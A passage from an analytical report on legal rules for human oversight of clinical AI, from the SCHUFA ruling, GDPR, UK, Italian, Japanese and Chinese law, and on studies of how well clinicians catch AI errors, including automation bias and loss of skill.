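The Court of Justice of the European Union made that much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also pointed out that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

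The court disagreed with that last claim. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automatic, and it significantly affected OQ because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how the score worked. Hospitals that buy clinical AI are often in the bank's position. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

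The ruling doesn't settle how much a human must do for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. The German court's question assumed an automatic score, so the judges had no human reviewer to assess. Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, offered an answer on the day of the judgment. His office's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) extended the ruling's reasoning to AI that selects suitable patients for a medical study. In his view, the person with the final say needs expertise, enough time to scrutinise the proposal, insight into how the software reached it, and the ability to override it.

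That is close to a test of real direction, and it includes time, which Article 14 omits. But it comes from a press release, and Fuchs presented these conditions as the court's standards when the judgment doesn't contain them. Guidelines that Europe's data-protection regulators had already endorsed are a better authority. They require oversight to be more than a token gesture and the overseer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

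### Applying the ruling to a clinical risk score

The Law Society of Ireland's *Ruling to concern service-providers using AI* reports that the law firm Matheson identified healthcare early on as one of the sectors where, under the ruling, Article 22 could apply to companies that supply automated support for others' decisions.

Suppose a company scores a hospital's heart-failure patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of being readmitted within a month. The hospital has a home-nursing programme with limited places, meant for patients who score 60 or more. A nurse signs every offer and refusal. Over a year, 500 patients score below 60, and she refuses 490 of them.

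Losing months of home nursing would probably count as a significant effect. The score is an automated assessment of a person's health, and the nurse followed it 98% of the time. If she was relying on it, the company that produced the score made the decision, even though she signed off on it.

Several things would follow:

- The company would need one of the exceptions to Article 22. Because the score uses health data, a contract with the patient would not be enough. It would need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.
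- If it relied on consent, the patient could ask for a human to intervene, put their own view and contest the result.
- The patient could ask the company for meaningful information about the logic behind the score, which the hospital may not have.

The 98% agreement rate doesn't prove reliance, though. If a cardiologist instead examined every patient and wrote down a recommendation before seeing the score, the two might still agree on 490 of these 500 patients, because a good cardiologist and a good score will agree most of the time. Banks seldom examine a borrower independently, so a high rate of agreement is much stronger evidence of reliance in lending. A hospital defending itself should produce the notes its doctors wrote before they saw the score, and the cases in which the score changed their minds. The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict need the same kind of evidence.

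The alert on the surgical ward fits the ruling less well. An alert brings a nurse to the bedside and takes nothing from the patient. The harm occurs when a patient is bleeding but his score stays low, so no nurse comes. A low credit score can also leave someone without help, but in that case a bank refuses the customer's request. On the ward there is no request to refuse, so I would not expect a court to find a "decision" there easily.

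Article 22 is also narrower than it first appears, because a patient can explicitly consent to an automated assessment and then has a right to a human only on request. The rule may also change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states had agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR, but talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

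### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the part on automated decisions. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers may make regulations on what qualifies.

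Overall, the Act loosened the law. Organisations may now make many significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and involve a human on request. But Parliament kept tighter limits for sensitive data, including health data, so the change does little for clinical software.

British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, and the new wording could lead them to a different conclusion. It refers to involvement in "the taking of the decision", so a judge could treat the heart-failure score as preparation and consider the nurse's role instead. The hospital might not do any better, though, because a nurse who saw only a number below 60 would have had little meaningful involvement in the 490 refusals.

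In English negligence law, a doctor's usual defence is that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Judges can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis, and have done so where a doctor failed to send a patient for tests despite a small risk of serious harm. Berz argues that a doctor doesn't have to defer to software just because it is more accurate on average. That duty would arise only once an institution had endorsed the tool and the doctor had enough information, about both the tool in general and the particular output, to make an informed judgment. This would move some of the burden to the hospital. Berz also thinks courts may draw conclusions against whoever failed to keep or disclose the records that would explain the output.

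### X-rays that nobody reads

Britain's strictest rule on human involvement is about radiation. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, an employer must make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. The people who carry out such tasks must have adequate training and the employer's authorisation. On an ordinary reading, these rules were written for people, so software can't fill that role.

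In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. A British hospital could buy such a product, but it could not lawfully use the software's report as the only evaluation of the image. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* that a physician still issues the final decision in all reported uses of AI in imaging, but Oxipit's software and the American eye exam are exceptions.

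The regulations allow a trained radiographer, not only a radiologist, to do the evaluation, and some hospitals leave certain X-rays to the doctor who requested them. An unattended report might therefore be workable if the requesting doctor also looked at the image and recorded a finding. She would then be the reader, so whether she looked properly would matter much more than before.

The rule also applies only to images made with ionising radiation, regardless of how hard they are to read. It covers a simple X-ray of a wrist but not an MRI scan of the brain, an ultrasound or a photograph of the retina. This is because radiation exposure carries a small risk that only a useful result can justify. As a result, a British clinic could use an autonomous eye exam without breaching the radiation rules, while a hospital that used autonomous software to read chest X-rays would breach them even if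 its software were more accurate.

### Italy, Japan and China

Italy's law on artificial intelligence, Law 132 of 2025, has applied since October 2025. Its health article describes AI as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and always leaves the decision to practitioners of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use. Another article provides for a national platform that will give health professionals non-binding suggestions. The wording on decisions is firmer than anything in the AI Act, but it doesn't define what deciding involves, so a doctor who approves every suggestion still formally makes the decision.

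Japan reached a similar position earlier and by a simpler route. In December 2018 the health ministry issued a notice on programs that use AI to support diagnosis and treatment, addressing Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which allows only physicians to practise medicine. Under the notice, the physician remains the one who diagnoses and treats, and bears responsibility for the final judgment. This settles whether using the software is lawful and whom patients can hold responsible. Because the notice doesn't require the physician to put any particular effort into the judgment, it also gives a clear legal basis for Elish's crumple zone.

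China's rules on online care, which the National Health Commission issued for trial use in 2022, are the most specific of the three. Doctors must verify their own identity before seeing patients online, and AI software may not pose as the doctor or provide care in the doctor's place. The treating doctor must issue each prescription personally, and the rules strictly forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically. Like Illinois's law on therapy, the rules ban specific acts.

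Chinese law also gives the patient a part in the decision. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, explains that doctors must describe a patient's condition and treatment, and must obtain explicit consent for surgery and for special examinations or treatments. Zhang fears that doctors who use AI will disclose everything to protect themselves, and that the duty to inform will become a formality. Zhang proposes four levels of medical AI, based on how much the software decides, and would have the duty to inform and liability vary with the level.

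### What each rule demands

| Rule | Applies from | Human present in each case? | Competence | Power to override | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | August 2028 for devices | No | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Only to avoid the ban, or on request | Yes, in regulators' guidelines | Yes, in regulators' guidelines | Must not be solely automated |
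| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | February 2026 | Only to avoid the limits, or on request | Not stated | Not stated | "Meaningful" involvement in it |
| UK radiation rules | 2018 | Yes, for each exposure | Yes | Not stated | Evaluation of the image only |
| Italy's AI law | October 2025 | Not stated | Medical qualification | Implied | Always the practitioner's |
| Japan's notice | 2018 | Not stated | Medical licence | Implied | The physician's, with responsibility |
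| China's online-care rules | 2022 | Yes | Medical licence | Not stated | The doctor's, including the prescription |

The rules could treat the software maker and the employer differently in the case of the telehealth doctor who approves 200 prescription renewals an hour. The maker could satisfy Article 14 by giving her clear information and a button to refuse, because her employer sets the pace. The employer might still fail its duty to give her the necessary support.

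Under Article 22 and the UK Act, an 18-second review of a summary looks like a token gesture, so the renewals would probably count as automated. The company could still continue them with patients' explicit consent, provided that a human was available to anyone who objected.

In Italy, the decision formally belongs to the human in charge, because she may refuse any request. In Japan, she would also be responsible for all 200 requests.

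Read literally, China's rules would prohibit the service if the software generated the prescriptions, even if a doctor spent ten minutes checking each one.

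## How well clinicians catch errors in AI output

Europe's AI Act, Japan's notice and the American mammography rules all rely on a qualified person to protect patients from software errors. This works only if that person notices the errors. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do, usually by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

### Planted errors

In an experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions, making the first ten correct to earn the radiologists' trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%, according to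 *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis.

Even the best group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with bad advice. But no patient's care depended on the answers, and nearly a third of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, far more than in systems hospitals use. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but that the experiment can't show how often they follow it at work.

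Later trials used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one run in Pakistan in mid-2025. Its 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20.

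If the planted errors did damage only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 percentage points, which is larger than the average loss. On that assumption, physicians given a wrong recommendation still put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time, compared with about 90% for the other group. The 62% includes physicians who caught the error and others who never saw it, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether half-wrong advice is worse than none.

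Physicians don't seem to be more easily misled by AI than by human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups.

### Errors the clinician would have made anyway

Agreeing with a wrong answer is not always deference. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients by voice, 260 times in all. In some consultations the doctors saw suggestions from an AI assistant, and in the rest the assistant ran unseen in the background. With the suggestions, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three answers 74.6% of the time, against 62.3% without. (The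 assistant's maker is among the authors' listed affiliations.)

When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first answer matched its suggestion in 56% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 39% if they couldn't. The study was small, so the difference may be due to chance. But even without seeing the suggestions, the doctors made many of the same mistakes as the assistant.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung specimens with and without AI software. The software displayed a wrong answer in 120 of the 5,264 readings done with it. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those 120 and ended with the software's wrong answer in 93. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong when working unaided, so those readings are not clear evidence that they deferred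 to the software. In the other 12, they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the software's incorrect one.

A hospital can reduce deference to AI output by giving reviewers more time or having them commit to an answer before they see the software's. Neither will help much with a specimen that the pathologist would have misread without the software. As software improves, its remaining errors will probably be concentrated in such cases, and review will catch a smaller share of them even if reviewers are as careful as ever.

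### Errors of omission

An omission is harder to review than a wrong suggestion because it gives the reviewer nothing to examine. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service screened 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study had few readers and the test contained an unusual number of errors, but the drop is large.

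Two-thirds of the prescribers whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed wanted software to stop and hand over a case when it was unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test of a similar safeguard with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made them overtreat and undertreat more often. When the researchers withheld the wrong predictions, clinicians recovered part of the lost accuracy but still undertreated more patients than they did without AI, possibly because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing serious was wrong.

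The experiment also made the safeguard look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and withheld exactly those. Software that relies on its own confidence estimates will withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. When a system withholds a prediction and leaves the case to the clinician, it should at least indicate that it has done so and why.

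Clinicians reviewing AI-drafted notes also catch errors more easily than omissions, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking. It cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, probably because a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said. The review adds that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

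Individual reviewers can't detect some AI failures. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse can dismiss a false alert at the bedside, but it takes an audit to find out how many sepsis cases the model missed.

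### Explanations, training and experience

The FDA's exemption for decision support relies on a clinician's being able to review the basis of a recommendation, so it matters whether explanations help her catch errors. Most of the evidence says they don't help reliably. In the 2023 experiment that Mia Bonta cited for AB 1979, adding visual explanations to the biased advice did not remove its effect, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes physicians who answered again after seeing a language model's misleading response, and then a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. The reasoning did not reduce the harm. (The statistical estimates in that study are so uncertain that only their direction is worth anything.)

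One reason, Sánchez suggests, is that most explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so a persuasive one can raise a clinician's trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. Sánchez is more hopeful about identifying sources and stating uncertainty. That fits the apixaban example, where the doctor could check the drug's label. None of these experiments tested whether clinicians check sources this way.

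Training is popular, but there is little evidence on whether it helps clinicians catch AI errors. All the physicians in the 2025 planted-error trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and the errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

There is better evidence for warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 trained physicians, six cases and planted errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half of the physicians saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

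The researchers produced the traffic light by averaging ratings from three other language models, so the physicians got better at spotting bad advice because they had help from other software. A hospital could well adopt this system, but it weakens the claim that the human is an independent check. It may also work less well in practice, because other models should detect an error that a researcher has inserted into one model's answer but would give a green light to an error they share.

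Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but only to a degree. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment resisted bad advice about twice as well as the beginners. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. The extra undertreatment in the respiratory study appeared only among clinicians new to AI. These findings complicate the access argument, because the places that most need clinical AI are short of the specialists who are best at checking it.

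### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI software may lose their ability to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

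The study covered 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study by Budzyń and colleagues was not randomised. Patients who had unaided procedures before and after the change may have differed, and the season or some other trend may have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered their skills. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of skill loss in medicine up to August 2026 and found only this study.

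Even if the loss of skill is real, a clinic that always uses the software probably still finds more adenomas. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the software is unavailable. It also matters for human direction generally, because a doctor has to rely on her unaided skill to find what the software missed. Current rules hardly measure that skill, since the mammograms a radiologist is required to read apparently count even if she saw the software's marks on every one. Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit unassisted performance and record how often clinicians disagree with the software.

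### When the software outperforms its supervisor

The rules on human direction mostly assume that the supervising clinician has better judgment than the AI. In a study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the clinicians' judgment was much worse. The researchers' system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It starts with the initial complaint and, like a doctor, has to ask for everything else.

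IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%. On 325 more typical cases, of emergency patients admitted to a hospital, the system was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%. The physicians could use reference materials, and the tests they ordered would have cost two to three times as much as the system's.

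The physicians worked alone, whereas a real hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays TechCrunch's report, also notes that GPT-5 by itself scored 78.9% on the difficult cases with a short prompt. Most of the advantage therefore comes from ordinary language models, which any doctor or patient can use. The gap was narrower in an earlier comparison on emergency patients, where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

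Nobody in Microsoft's comparison reviewed the system's answers, but some arithmetic shows how hard it would be to do that well. Suppose one of these physicians reviewed the answers to 100 of the difficult cases, and her mistakes were unrelated to the system's. The system would be wrong in 17 cases, and she would know the right answer in about six of them. She would also have the wrong answer in about 53 cases that the system got right. If she corrected all six errors but wrongly overruled the system in seven of the 53, her review would add more errors than it removed. In 100 of the emergency cases, she would know the right answer in about nine that the system got wrong and have the wrong answer in about 43 that it got right.

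In several studies researchers measured AI alone as well as clinicians with AI:

| Test | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written cases, 50 physicians, GPT-4 (score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Up to six written cases, 58 trained physicians (score) | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Lung specimens, 5,264 readings (accuracy) | 82.8% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| Microsoft, 304 difficult cases (accuracy) | 36.1% | Not tested | 83.2% |
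| Microsoft, 325 emergency cases (accuracy) | 46.8% | Not tested | 80.3% |

The GPT-4 trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers suspected that physicians had written poor prompts or kept their first impressions when the model disagreed, but they tested neither explanation. The physicians in the next row, from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gained far more from their model. Training may be the reason, but they also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve.

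*AI Consilium* summarises two more randomised trials with similar results. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, from 2026, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own view, but they did not clearly outperform the AI. These results give only modest support to the nurses' union, whose case for commanding the software rather than signing off on its output is strongest if clinicians decide before they see its answer.

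The lung trial comes closest to measuring how clinicians' review affects accuracy. Its researchers correctly reported that the software helped pathologists, who corrected 477 diagnoses and changed 32 from right to wrong. But the pathologists still made more errors than the software. It displayed a wrong answer 120 times, while the pathologists who could see its answers were wrong 460 times. In 366 of those 460 cases, the software had displayed the right answer. The pathologists kept about 14 wrong diagnoses of their own for every software error they caught.

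This doesn't prove that the laboratory would do better without pathologists. A pathologist with a real patient can order another stain or ask a colleague, and may notice something on the slide that the software was not built to find. Every error also counts the same in these totals, though the 26 that the pathologists caught may have been more dangerous than the ones they added. Still, a rule requiring a pathologist to make the final diagnosis would have lowered the accuracy of these results, so a lawmaker who favours such a rule needs a reason other than accuracy on the task, perhaps accountability.

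Mock jurors' verdicts put pressure on a reviewer to agree with the software. If the software is usually right, this pressure improves her average accuracy but makes her less likely to catch its rare mistakes, even though catching them is her legal duty.

### From written cases to patients

Most of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases, so clinicians may catch more or fewer errors in routine care. They may catch more because they can examine the patient, call the family and see how things look the next day. But the physicians in the planted-error trial averaged more than 12 minutes per case and knew somebody was assessing them, which may have helped them catch errors they would miss in practice. The telehealth doctor sees only a written summary, like clinicians in a test, but has 18 seconds to read it.

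Error rates differ even more. Researchers made 30% to 50% of the advice wrong so that a short test would contain enough errors to study, while the lung software was wrong about once in 44 readings. Advice that is rarely wrong causes less total harm, but a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row is probably less alert than a volunteer in an experiment. None of these trials ran long enough to test this, and none measured harm to patients.

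Sweden's MASAI trial, the largest randomised trial in this area, assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, and gave radiologists 44% less reading to do. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, which suggests that the time saved did not lead to more missed tumours. The trial is good evidence that radiologists with AI can match or beat radiologists without it, but it does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because no group received the AI's results unreviewed.

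A direct test of human direction would send some of a system's outputs to patients after a clinician's review and others without review, then follow both groups. In the trial by Vedadi and colleagues, the overseeing physicians reviewed every g-AMIE case, and physicians also reviewed every case in Utah's first phase. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will have consenting patients use the system alongside their normal treatment, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The comparison will show how often the two disagree and perhaps which was right, but no patient will receive care that the system alone decided. An unreviewed group would be illegal in many places, because the law already requires the review that the trial would test. Utah's sandbox is one of the few places where researchers could include one.
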